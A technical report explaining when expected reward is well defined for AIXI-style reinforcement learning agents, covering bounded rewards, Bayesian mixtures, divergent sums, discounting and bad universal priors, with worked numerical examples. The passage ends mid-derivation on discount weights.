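# When expected reward is well defined for reinforcement learning agents in unknown environments

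## How an agent computes expected reward when it does not know its environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn how to act from a numerical signal called reward. After each action, the agent receives some information and a reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Because actions rarely have certain outcomes, the agent maximises expected reward, which is the average of the total rewards it might receive, weighted by their probabilities.

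Much of the field studies restricted environments, such as games in which the current position contains everything the agent needs to know. The theory of universal artificial intelligence drops such restrictions. It centres on AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and that treats every computable environment as possible. No program can compute AIXI's choices, but researchers use it as a model of a perfect learner. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. Another agent may still earn more in a particular environment.

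An agent that compares expected rewards is comparing averages, so those averages need to be numbers. But an average over infinitely many hypotheses can be finite, infinite or undefined, depending on assumptions that are easy to miss because papers often state them in a line or two.

### The interaction cycle

At each time step t, the agent chooses an action a_t and then receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move the motors in its limbs and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

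The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every history. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each next percept e, given the history h and the latest action a. The set-up allows the percept at step 1,000 to depend on the action at step 3, and some actions may lead to traps that no later action can escape.

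A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history: multiply, step by step, the probability that the policy gives to each action by the probability that the environment gives to each percept. From these probabilities comes the value V(π, ν), the expected total reward of policy π in environment ν:

V(π, ν) = E[γ_1 r_1 + γ_2 r_2 + γ_3 r_3 + …]

The weights γ_t make up the discount function, which sets how much a reward at step t counts. Weights of 1 up to some last step m and 0 afterwards describe an agent with a finite lifetime. If the agent knew ν, it would only have to find the policy with the highest V(π, ν), which is a planning problem.

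### Averaging over hypotheses

An agent that does not know its environment starts from a hypothesis class, a countable set of environments, and gives each member ν a positive prior probability w(ν). As the history grows, the agent updates these weights by Bayes' rule. Write ν(h) for the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h when the agent takes the actions in h. Then

ξ(h) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(h)  and  w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

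Here ξ is the mixture, the average of all hypotheses weighted by their prior probabilities, and w(ν | h) is the posterior weight of ν after history h. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* allows any class that includes the true environment.

For example, suppose a lever gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is 0.9 under hypothesis A and 0.3 under hypothesis B, and the agent starts with a weight of one half on each. Under the mixture, the expected reward of the first pull is 0.6. If that pull gives 1, the posterior weight of A is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, and the expected reward of the next pull rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. If it gives 0, the weight of A falls to 0.125 and the expected reward to 0.375.

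The mixture is itself a rule that gives probabilities to percepts, so a policy has a value in it as it has in any other environment. Leike shows that this value is the average of the values under the separate hypotheses:

V(π, ξ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V(π, ν)

and that the same holds after any history h if w(ν | h) replaces w(ν). The left side averages over everything that might happen. The right side first averages over what might happen under each hypothesis, then over the hypotheses. With bounded rewards the two orders of averaging agree. Without bounds they can come apart.

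The highest expected reward an agent can achieve without knowing its environment is at most the weighted average of the highest it could achieve in each possible environment if it knew which one it was in. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind the left door under one hypothesis and behind the right door under another, the hypotheses have equal weight, and the agent can choose only once. An agent that knew the environment would earn 1 in either case, but one that doesn't know it earns 1/2 on average however it chooses, because it must use the same policy under both hypotheses.

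### The universal prior and AIXI's choice rule

AIXI's hypothesis class contains roughly every environment that a computer program can simulate. The weight of each environment depends on its Kolmogorov complexity. For a fixed universal computer U, the complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U produce x. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

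The universal prior gives environment ν a weight of 2^-K(ν). Each extra bit of K(ν) halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents such a prior as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the observations and Ockham's preference for the simplest. The weights add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, a result on program lengths, so they can serve as probabilities. Changing the universal computer U changes K by at most a constant, but Leike warns that some universal computers are bad choices for AIXI.

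Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the simplest version of the agent on one line. At step k, AIXI takes the action

a_k := arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^-ℓ(q)

where the last sum runs over all programs q for which U(q, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m. The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the current step, and m is the last step of the agent's life.
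- q is a program that acts as a deterministic environment, and U(q, a_1…a_m) is the sequence of percepts that q produces when the agent takes the actions a_1 to a_m.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, which makes 2^-ℓ(q) its prior weight. The sum of these weights is the universal mixture ξ.
- r_k + … + r_m is the total reward from the current step to the last.
- Each Σ over a percept e adds up the possible percepts at that step, and each max over an action a picks the best action for the history up to that point. The arg max at the front returns the action itself instead of the reward it leads to.

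The formula fixes the actions and percepts before step k at their actual values, so any program that would have produced a different past drops out of the sum. This accounts for learning without a separate term. Noisy environments need no separate term either, because a weighted collection of deterministic programs behaves like a noisy environment.

The calculation alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts because actions and percepts alternate. In the two-door example, suppose the agent first receives a percept that reveals where the prize is. Finding the best door for each percept and then averaging over the percepts gives the correct value, 1, since the agent can act on what it sees. Finding the single door with the best average gives 1/2, because it treats the agent as having to choose before it sees the percept. If no percept reveals the prize before the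 choice, finding the best door for each outcome and then averaging would be wrong, because it would let the agent choose after seeing the result.

Hutter's 2003 paper also gives an equivalent form of the rule, in which AIXI weights the total reward under each program q that fits the history by 2^-ℓ(q) and picks the policy with the largest sum. Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32. The shorter program gives a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for action B, while the longer one gives 0 for A and 10 for B. Action A then scores 1/8 and action B scores 10/32, so the agent chooses B, although the program that rewards B is only a quarter as probable as the other. (Dividing both scores by the total weight gives proper averages, 0.8 and 2, and leaves the choice unchanged.) A large enough reward can make up for a small weight, and this is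 the source of all the problems with the sum over hypotheses.

An expected reward can be well defined even if no algorithm can compute it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI with an infinite future, under Hutter's original definition of its value, is not limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action. Their assumptions confine rewards to between 0 and 1, so the values in the theorem are well defined.

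### Finite, infinite and undefined expectations

Let X be the total reward, a quantity that depends on which hypothesis is true and on what happens under it. Split X into a positive part, X⁺ = max(X, 0), and a negative part, X⁻ = max(−X, 0), so that X = X⁺ − X⁻. Neither part ever falls below zero. An average of such numbers always has an answer if infinity counts as one, because the running total can only rise: either it levels off or it grows past every limit. The expectation of X is then

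E[X] = E[X⁺] − E[X⁻]

The expectation is finite if both averages on the right are finite. It is plus infinity if only the positive part has an infinite average, and minus infinity if only the negative part does. If both averages are infinite, the expectation is undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no value.

Suppose an agent numbers its hypotheses k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives hypothesis k the weight 2^-k, so that the weights add up to 1. Under hypothesis k, pressing a button gives a reward of 2^k, and no further reward follows.

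| k | Weight | Payment | Contribution to the average | Contribution if no payment exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 128 | 1 | 0.78125 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 256 | 1 | 0.390625 |
| all k | 1 | | infinite | 7.5625 |

The payment is a finite number under each hypothesis, but each hypothesis adds exactly 1 to the expected reward of pressing the button. Since there are infinitely many hypotheses, the expected reward is infinite.

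An agent that chooses between actions by comparing expected rewards chooses badly when some of them are infinite. A second button that pays 2^k + 1 under hypothesis k pays more than the original button whichever hypothesis is true, but both have infinite expected reward, so the agent cannot prefer the second. An action with a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the original button also has infinite expected reward, so the agent ranks it above a guaranteed payment of any finite size. The amount a button actually pays is also always finite, and so less than its expected reward.

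Learning does not reliably make the average finite. Suppose that before pressing, the agent finds evidence that rules out the first n hypotheses and does not distinguish among the others. Each remaining hypothesis then has 2^n times its old weight, so it contributes 2^n to the average instead of 1, and the sum is still infinite. The average becomes finite only if the evidence leaves a finite number of hypotheses or shifts weight away from the large payments fast enough.

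With payments of (−2)^k, the hypotheses contribute −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. The gains from the even-numbered hypotheses add up to infinity, and so do the losses from the odd-numbered ones, so the expectation is undefined. Any total depends on the order in which the hypotheses are listed, and the agent's beliefs give no reason to prefer one order over another. Pairing each loss with the next gain gives zero. Listing two gains for every loss still uses each hypothesis exactly once, but makes the running total grow without limit, while listing two losses for every gain makes it fall without limit.

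Expected reward can also be undefined when its value under each hypothesis is finite. Suppose hypothesis k has prior probability 2^−k and gives a reward of either 2^k or −2^k, decided by a fair coin toss. The expected reward under each hypothesis is exactly 0, so averaging over the hypotheses gives 0. But the average over all hypotheses and coin tosses together is undefined, because gains and losses each contribute 1/2 for every k and both totals are infinite. Since averaging in two steps can hide this problem, the split into positive and negative parts has to apply to the rewards themselves and not to the expected reward under each hypothesis.

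### Why the bound has to be common to all hypotheses

Capping every payment at 100 makes the original button's expected reward finite, at 7.5625. Hypotheses 1 to 6 pay less than 100, so they still contribute 1 each. All later hypotheses now pay exactly 100, and their weights add up to 1/64, so together they contribute 100/64 = 1.5625.

Payments were bounded before the cap as well, in a sense. Hypothesis k never pays more than 2^k, so each hypothesis has a limit of its own. What the uncapped case lacks is a common bound, one limit B on the size of the reward that holds under every hypothesis at once. With a common bound the proof that the average is finite takes a line. If the total reward x_k under hypothesis k always lies between −B and B, then

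|Σ_k w_k x_k| ≤ Σ_k w_k |x_k| ≤ B · Σ_k w_k ≤ B

Bounding the reward in each environment separately is not enough, because the agent computes expected reward over a mixture of the environments. To an agent that does not know k, pressing the button is a lottery that gives a reward of 2^k with probability 2^-k, so the possible rewards have no upper bound. A bound shared by all the environments would also bound the mixture. For an agent in an unknown environment, "rewards are bounded" therefore has to mean that the same bound holds in every environment in the class.

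The bound has to apply both above and below. If payments of (−2)^k are capped at 100 but have no floor, the average gain is finite but the average loss is infinite, so the expectation is minus infinity. With a floor of −100 as well, the expectation is about −0.52.

A common bound makes the expected reward finite, but its value depends on the bound. When the cap is 2^n, pressing the button has an expected reward of n + 1, which grows without limit as the cap rises. Suppose the agent can instead take a certain reward of 10. With the same beliefs, it takes the 10 if the cap is 100, but presses the button if the cap is one million, because the expected reward is then about 20.9.

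A common bound is not strictly necessary either. If hypothesis k pays k instead of 2^k, payments have no upper limit, but the weights shrink so much faster than the payments grow that the average is 2. Under the universal prior, far fewer unbounded payment schemes have a finite average, because very short programs can specify enormous payments. A general divergence theorem makes this argument rigorous. Work on AIXI usually assumes a common bound from the start, as Hutter does when he confines every reward to a fixed interval.

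### Where the calculation can fail

Expected reward can be infinite even in a single environment that the agent knows completely, if there is no limit on how large a single reward can be. In the St. Petersburg game, a machine tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays 2^k if that happens on toss k. The expected payout is infinite, as it is for the button.

Even if every reward is small, the total over an infinite lifetime may not be a finite number. A reward of 1 at every step has an infinite sum, and the running total of rewards that alternate between 1 and −1 never converges. Hutter says he gives the agent a finite lifetime m mainly because the limit as m goes to infinity might not exist, rather than for computability. The other standard remedy is to discount rewards using weights with a finite sum.

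A program can run forever without producing its next output. An environment built on such a program does not assign all of its probability to percepts, and is called a semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can filter these programs out of the class. The agent therefore has to keep them, and its expected reward depends on a convention for valuing the unassigned probability.

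The sum over hypotheses can diverge even when each hypothesis passes all these tests on its own. The button gives a reward once, the reward is bounded under each hypothesis, and no probability is left unassigned, but the button's expected reward is still infinite.

Finally, there may be no best policy even when every policy has a finite value. Suppose an agent can wait or collect a one-time reward, which is 1 − 1/t at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but waiting forever earns nothing, so policies can have values arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to it. If the reward is discounted by 2^-t, the best policy is to collect it at step 2. Leike cites a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that every environment has an optimal policy if rewards have a common bound, the discount weights have a finite sum, and the sets of actions and percepts are finite. The theorem does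 not cover other kinds of goals, and Wyeth and Hutter note that optimal policies are commonly undefined when the goal is a tail event, meaning one whose occurrence cannot be determined from any finite history.

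## Bounding the size of each reward

The simplest way to give every environment the same bound is to restrict the rewards that the agent can receive. Papers on AIXI usually state this restriction in a short list of assumptions before the first theorem.

### Hutter's finiteness assumption

Hutter makes four assumptions throughout his 2003 paper, to avoid what he calls "cumbersome convergence and existence considerations".

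| Assumption | What it secures |
|---|---|
| The set of percepts is finite | Expected rewards exist |
| Every reward lies between 0 and a fixed number r_max | Expected rewards exist, and the time-bounded agent AIXItl works |
| The set of actions is finite | Some action is the best one |
| The agent's last step m is finite | The technical and philosophical problems of an infinite future do not arise |

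AIXItl is a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle, because it considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each a limited computation time t. It is the only part of Hutter's theory for which he says rewards must not be negative. The other results need a lower limit on rewards, but it can be any number.

The first two assumptions overlap. Each percept includes a reward, so an agent with finitely many possible percepts has finitely many possible rewards, including a largest and a smallest. The set of percepts is the same in every environment because it contains everything the agent's input channel can carry. A finite set of percepts therefore gives the same reward bounds in every environment, even if nobody states them.

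Suppose, for example, that the channel encodes each reward as a 64-bit whole number, so no reward can exceed 2^64 − 1. The button's reward under hypothesis k is 2^k. If the channel sends the maximum whenever this reward would exceed it, the expected reward of pressing the button is almost exactly 65. This expected reward is finite, but it depends on how many bits the engineers chose for the channel.

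Bounded rewards are also enough when the set of percepts is infinite. An agent might read a temperature with infinitely many possible values and receive a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on it, and its expected reward would still exist. Hutter notes that expected rewards exist if either the rewards are bounded or the set of percepts is finite, but that some results need both assumptions. A finite set can still be very large. He has in mind an agent with a video camera and about 2^65536 possible combinations of action and percept, although its only rewards might be 0 and 1.

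Limiting the agent to finitely many actions also ensures that at least one action has the highest value. If an agent could name any positive whole number n for a reward of 1 − 1/n, no choice would be best, just as no step was best for collecting the reward that grew with waiting.

### What later papers keep and change

Hutter says that many of his theorems still hold if one relaxes some of these assumptions, and later papers have relaxed most of them, but not the bound on rewards. In their paper on the computability of AIXI, Leike and Hutter replace the finite lifetime with discount weights that have a finite sum. They keep the sets of actions and percepts finite and require rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

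*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presents the first practical agent based directly on AIXI. The agent replaces the mixture over all programs with one that a computer can handle, and estimates the best action by sampling possible futures. The sets of actions, observations and rewards are assumed to be finite, and the agent always looks a fixed number of steps ahead.

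In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2019) allows negative rewards, on the grounds that only AIXItl needs to exclude them and that the restriction is easy to fix. He still takes rewards from a finite set between a minimum and a maximum. For his own computable agents, he also requires every reward to be rational.

| Paper | Possible rewards | How far ahead the agent looks |
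|---|---|---|
| Hutter | From 0 to r_max | To a fixed last step m |
| Leike and Hutter | From 0 to 1 | Without limit, with discount weights that have a finite sum |
| Veness and colleagues | A finite set | m steps from the current one |
| Katayama | A finite set from r_min to r_max, which may be negative | To a step that may depend on the current one |

### Why every value lies between 0 and 1

Let Γ be the sum of the discount weights, γ_1 + γ_2 + γ_3 + …, and assume that it is finite and greater than zero. Many papers divide the value by Γ, which makes it a weighted average of rewards instead of a total:

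V(π, ν) = (1/Γ) · E[γ_1 r_1 + γ_2 r_2 + γ_3 r_3 + …]

This is the normalised value. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then on every possible history

0 ≤ γ_1 r_1 + γ_2 r_2 + … ≤ γ_1 + γ_2 + … = Γ

Dividing by Γ gives a number between 0 and 1, so the average over all histories is also between 0 and 1. This bound holds for every policy in every environment because the argument uses no property of either. The same proof works for the value after some history, with the weights of the remaining steps.

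*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention with the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, where γ is less than 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so normalising means multiplying by 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 100 and a normalised value of 1. Normalising doesn't change which policy has the highest value, because it multiplies every value by the same positive number.

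A common bound also limits how much the distant future can matter. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use the fact that two policies that act alike for the first k steps have the same expected rewards over those steps. Afterwards their values can differ by at most 1, so the overall difference is at most the share of the discount weight that lies after step k. With weights of 2^-t, the values of two policies that act alike for the first ten steps differ by at most 1/1,024 in any environment.

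Bounded rewards also justify the equation that relates a policy's value in the mixture to its values under the separate hypotheses. Write P_ν(h) for the probability that policy π and environment ν together produce history h. Under the mixture, the same history has probability Σ_ν w(ν) · P_ν(h), because the policy's own probabilities are the same under every hypothesis. The expected reward at step t is therefore

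Σ_h r_t(h) · Σ_ν w(ν) · P_ν(h) = Σ_ν w(ν) · Σ_h r_t(h) · P_ν(h)

where h runs over the histories of length t and r_t(h) is the last reward in h. The two sides add up the same terms in a different order. None of the terms is negative, so the order makes no difference. Multiplying by γ_t/Γ and adding up over all steps, which again involves no negative terms, gives

V(π, ξ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Each value on the right is at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so the result is also at most 1. If rewards can be negative but stay between −B and B, the sums still agree, because the absolute values of the terms have a finite total. For the button that pays (−2)^k, that total is infinite, and the order of summation matters.

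### Three hypotheses before and after an update

Suppose an agent pulls a lever twice, choosing the left or right lever each time. Each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the two pulls count equally, so the normalised value is the average of the two expected rewards. The agent considers three hypotheses about how often each lever gives a 1.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Chance of 1, left | Chance of 1, right | Weight after left gives 0 |
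|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2/9 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3/9 |
| C | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4/9 |

Before the first pull, the mixture gives the left lever an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.55, and the right lever 0.50. Suppose the agent pulls left and gets 0. With the updated weights in the last column, the left lever's expected reward is 0.40 and the right lever's is 0.60, so the agent switches to the right lever. If the first pull gives 1 instead, the weights become 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. The left lever's expected reward is then about 0.67 and the right lever's about 0.42, so the agent stays with the left lever.

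So the best policy is to pull left, then stay after a 1 and switch after a 0. Its value is 0.75 under hypothesis A, 0.52 under B and 0.36 under C, and the weighted average of these is 0.595. A direct calculation in the mixture gives the same result, because the first pull has an expected reward of 0.55 and the second 0.64, which average 0.595. The equation therefore holds for policies that learn, as long as the value under each hypothesis is calculated from the actions the policy would take under that hypothesis.

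Veness and colleagues point out that an agent with finitely many hypotheses can update such weights in time proportional to the number of hypotheses. Each update only redistributes weight among values between 0 and 1, so no observation can push the agent's expected reward out of that range.

### Rescaling rewards

The range from 0 to 1 looks special, but any bounded range would do. Replace each reward r by c·r + d, where c is a positive number and d is any number. At every step the expected reward becomes c times its old value plus d, as long as the probabilities of all percepts add up to 1. Averaging over steps with the normalised weights gives

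new value = c · old value + d

for every policy. The policy that had the highest value before still has it.

If the levers pay −5 and 15 instead of 0 and 1, then c is 20 and d is −5. The value of the best policy changes from 0.595 to 6.9. The value of the best policy that starts with the right lever changes from 0.5575 to 6.15, which is still lower. Adding a constant can make all rewards non-negative without changing what the agent does, so Katayama can allow negative rewards with little difficulty.

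The number c must be positive, because a negative c would turn the best policy into the worst. Leike and Hutter use this reversal to argue that collecting the least possible reward is as hard as collecting the most. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it.

Adding d does not change the best policy when every policy receives d at every step. In environments that may stop producing percepts, d acts as a bonus or a penalty for continuing, and the best policy can change, so Leike and Hutter limit the remark about rescaling in their computability paper to environments whose probabilities add up to 1.

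Rescaling cannot bound an unbounded set of rewards, since multiplying them by c and adding d leaves the set unbounded. A formula such as r/(1 + r) maps all non-negative rewards into the range from 0 to 1, but it changes the agent's preferences. The original agent prefers an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worth 50 on average, to a certain reward of 10. After the mapping, the gamble is worth about 0.50 and the certain reward about 0.91, so the agent prefers the certain reward.

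### A measure of intelligence

The bound also makes it possible to score an agent across every computable environment. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version, which they write with the Greek letter upsilon, is

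Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^-K(μ) · V(π, μ)

where μ runs over the computable environments that meet their condition on rewards. Simpler environments count for more. By the result on mixtures, the sum equals V(π, ξ), the value of the agent's policy in the universal mixture of these environments.

Legg and Hutter take each reward from a finite set of rational numbers between 0 and 1, and require that the total reward in an environment never exceed 1. They could have normalised by discount weights instead, but the score would then depend on how much the chosen weights favour early rewards, and they wanted a single test. Under their condition, each environment determines how much early rewards are favoured.

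They anticipate the objection that a chess program can easily obey a limit on total reward, but there is no reason to expect the universe to. They reply that the universe contains no rewards for particular agents. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the world by some goal system, such as the one that makes touching a hot object painful. The limit would then restrict the goal system, which they include in the environment only for convenience.

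Since no value exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, Υ lies between 0 and 1 for every agent. No environment can contribute more than its own weight. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which performs very well in a chess environment and poorly in almost all others. If the shortest program for the chess environment had 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^-1000 to Deep Blue's score. With unbounded rewards, one complex environment could outweigh all the simple ones.

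The same reasoning shows that finitely many environments determine the score to any desired accuracy. Because the weights have a finite sum, the total weight outside a finite set of environments can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough set. With a bound of 1, the omitted environments contribute at most that weight to the score.

Leike and Hutter add that in their version of the measure no agent scores exactly 0 or exactly 1. Their class includes an environment that always gives a reward of 1, which keeps every agent's score above 0, and one that always gives a reward of 0, which keeps every score below 1.

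AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same universal computer U as the measure. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the relative scores of two agents can change with U, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents when U changes from one simple computer to another. Nine years later, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be when U can be any universal computer.

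### Bad universal priors

A finite expected reward does not show that an agent's beliefs are sensible. Leike and Hutter keep all the assumptions that make values finite and guarantee a best policy, but construct universal priors under which AIXI behaves badly. Each of these priors gives every hypothesis in AIXI's class a positive weight, as a universal prior must.

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior makes every policy equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. They build a universal computer that reads m extra bits before each program and swaps the two actions at every step where the extra bit is 1. With m = 1, each program that rewards action 1 is matched by an equally weighted version that rewards action 0, so the two actions earn the same reward on average. The same cancellation happens over all m steps, so under this prior the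 first m percepts do not depend on the agent's actions, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any computable policy π that one cares to choose, however poor. It puts most of its weight on an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

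ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, the environment ν and the mixture ξ predict the same percepts, so experience cannot tell them apart. After any such history the posterior weight of ν is still 1/(1 + ε), and that of ξ is still ε/(1 + ε).

At each step the agent compares the value of following π with the value of deviating:

- Following π has the same value under ν as under ξ, so its value in the new mixture is V(π, ξ) after the history so far.
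- Deviating is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

The agent therefore follows π as long as π's expected value is above ε. With ε = 0.01, a policy π with an expected value of 0.05 beats every alternative, because no alternative can have an expected value above about 0.0099. The proof depends on the upper limit of 1, which keeps the expectation finite and also limits the value of any deviation from π.

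Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. When an agent has to choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, the same kind of prior can keep it at any machine that pays something on average. The threat of losing future reward affects only an agent that looks ahead, so an AIXI that considers only the next reward does succeed at predicting bits.

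These priors also undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. For any version of Υ, some universal prior produces an AIXI whose score is arbitrarily close to the minimum. And for any computable policy, including one that always does nothing, some version of Υ gives it almost the highest possible score. AIXI is therefore optimal in expected reward across all computable environments only relative to the prior that supplies the weights.

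Pareto optimality does not depend on weights, but it does not help choose between policies in the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, because for any rival there is an environment that rewards the original policy and punishes the rival.

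Whether these results count against AIXI depends on whether the bad priors can be ruled out on principle. Leike and Hutter call the universal computers behind these priors unnatural, but report that no satisfactory definition of a natural one exists. One proposal is to require that the chosen computer and some reference computer can each simulate the other with a short translation program. This would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since Leike and Hutter's construction needs up to m extra bits to simulate the reference computer. The requirement is much less effective against dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.001, a dogmatic prior's computer needs only ten extra bits to simulate the reference computer, and the translation in the other direction is short if π is simple. The proposal also leaves open which reference computer to use.

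For AIXItl, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents the agent from taking any action at all.

More experience does not necessarily correct a bad prior. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy, but it may never learn the value of actions it doesn't try, and a dogmatic prior keeps it from trying them.

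Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, restated the problem in 2025. They write that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but that this is false in general because whether it does so depends on the prior. They still describe AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, and suggest adding exploration. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to the hypotheses' current weights, and acts for a while as if it were true.

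Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Lattimore that adds phases of exploration to Bayesian planning. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment of the class, whichever universal computer defines the prior. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also bring this shortfall to zero by falling into a trap, where the best achievable value may be very low and easy to reach.

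## Adding up reward over time

Even if each reward is bounded, the total can be infinite when an agent runs forever. For example, an agent that receives 1 at every step and an agent that receives 1/2 at every step both accumulate infinite reward, so we cannot use total reward to rank the first above the second.

The expected total can also be infinite under the mixture when it is finite under every hypothesis. Suppose hypothesis k has weight 2^-k and says that pressing a button gives a reward of 1 per step for 2^k steps. No single reward exceeds 1, but each hypothesis adds 2^-k · 2^k = 1 to the expected total, so the total is infinite. This is the button example from the start of the report, with the large reward split into many small ones.

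The four common remedies are ending the interaction at a fixed step, discounting later rewards, limiting the total reward the environment can give, and replacing the total with an average.

### A fixed lifetime

The agent can simply stop counting at some last step m:

V(π, ν) = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m]

If each reward is between 0 and 1, the total over the first m steps is at most m in every environment. If m is 100 and the agent presses the button immediately, it receives the full reward under hypotheses 1 to 6 and 100 under every later one. The expected total is therefore 7.5625, the same as with a cap of 100 on a single reward. Leike and Hutter note in their computability paper that only finitely many policies differ over the first m steps, so one of them must have the highest value.

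A drawback of a fixed lifetime is that someone has to know m. Hutter (2003) writes that, in practice, how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how good its outputs are. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that a fixed lifetime also makes it impossible to study the agent's long-run behavior. And reward counts the same whether it comes early or late, as long as it comes by step m.

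Choosing an enormous m in the hope that its exact value won't matter can fail badly. Hutter gives an example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday. It receives a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the best policy is to work for 100 days and take the remaining 10,000 off, for a total reward of 10,000. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give only about 6,733.

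The longer the lifetime m, the longer the best policy works before its first holiday, roughly √m days. As m goes to infinity, these policies approach working every day, which earns nothing and is the worst possible behaviour. An action can still be defined for an infinite lifetime, as Hutter describes, by taking one that is best for arbitrarily large values of m. Such an action always exists when there are finitely many actions, but here it is always "work". Hutter was unsure whether the choice of m would turn out to be a central or a marginal problem, provided m is large and simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16).

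### Discount weights with a finite sum

Discounting removes the last step. Let Γ_k be the weight that remains from step k onwards:

Γ_k = γ_k + γ_{k+1} + γ_{k+2} + …

If Γ_1 is finite, so is every later Γ_k, and the normalised value of the future from step k is

V_k = (1/Γ_k) · E[γ_k r_k + γ_{k+1} r_{k+1} + …]

which lies between 0 and 1 whenever each reward does. With weights of 0.9^t, no stream of payments can have a discounted total above 9, and pressing the button is worth about 3.28.

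This works in every environment with bounded rewards, without any further restriction on what the environment does. The price is that the weights decide how far ahead the agent plans. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures this by the effective horizon, the smallest number of steps h after which at most half of the remaining weight is left:

Γ_{k+h} ≤ ½ · Γ_k

Geometric discounting uses the weights γ^t for some fixed γ below 1. Summing the series gives

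Γ_k = γ^k + γ^{k+1} + … = γ^k / (1 − γ), and so Γ_{k+h} / Γ_k = γ^h

The ratio does not depend on the step k, so the agent looks equally far ahead at step 10 and at step 10 million. The ratio falls to one half when h reaches ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which rounds up to 14 steps for γ = 0.95 and 69 steps for γ = 0.99.

Now take γ_t = 1/t². There is no equally neat formula for the remaining weight, but 1/t² lies between two expressions that are easy to add up:

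1/t − 1/(t+1) < 1/t² < 1/(t−1) − 1/t

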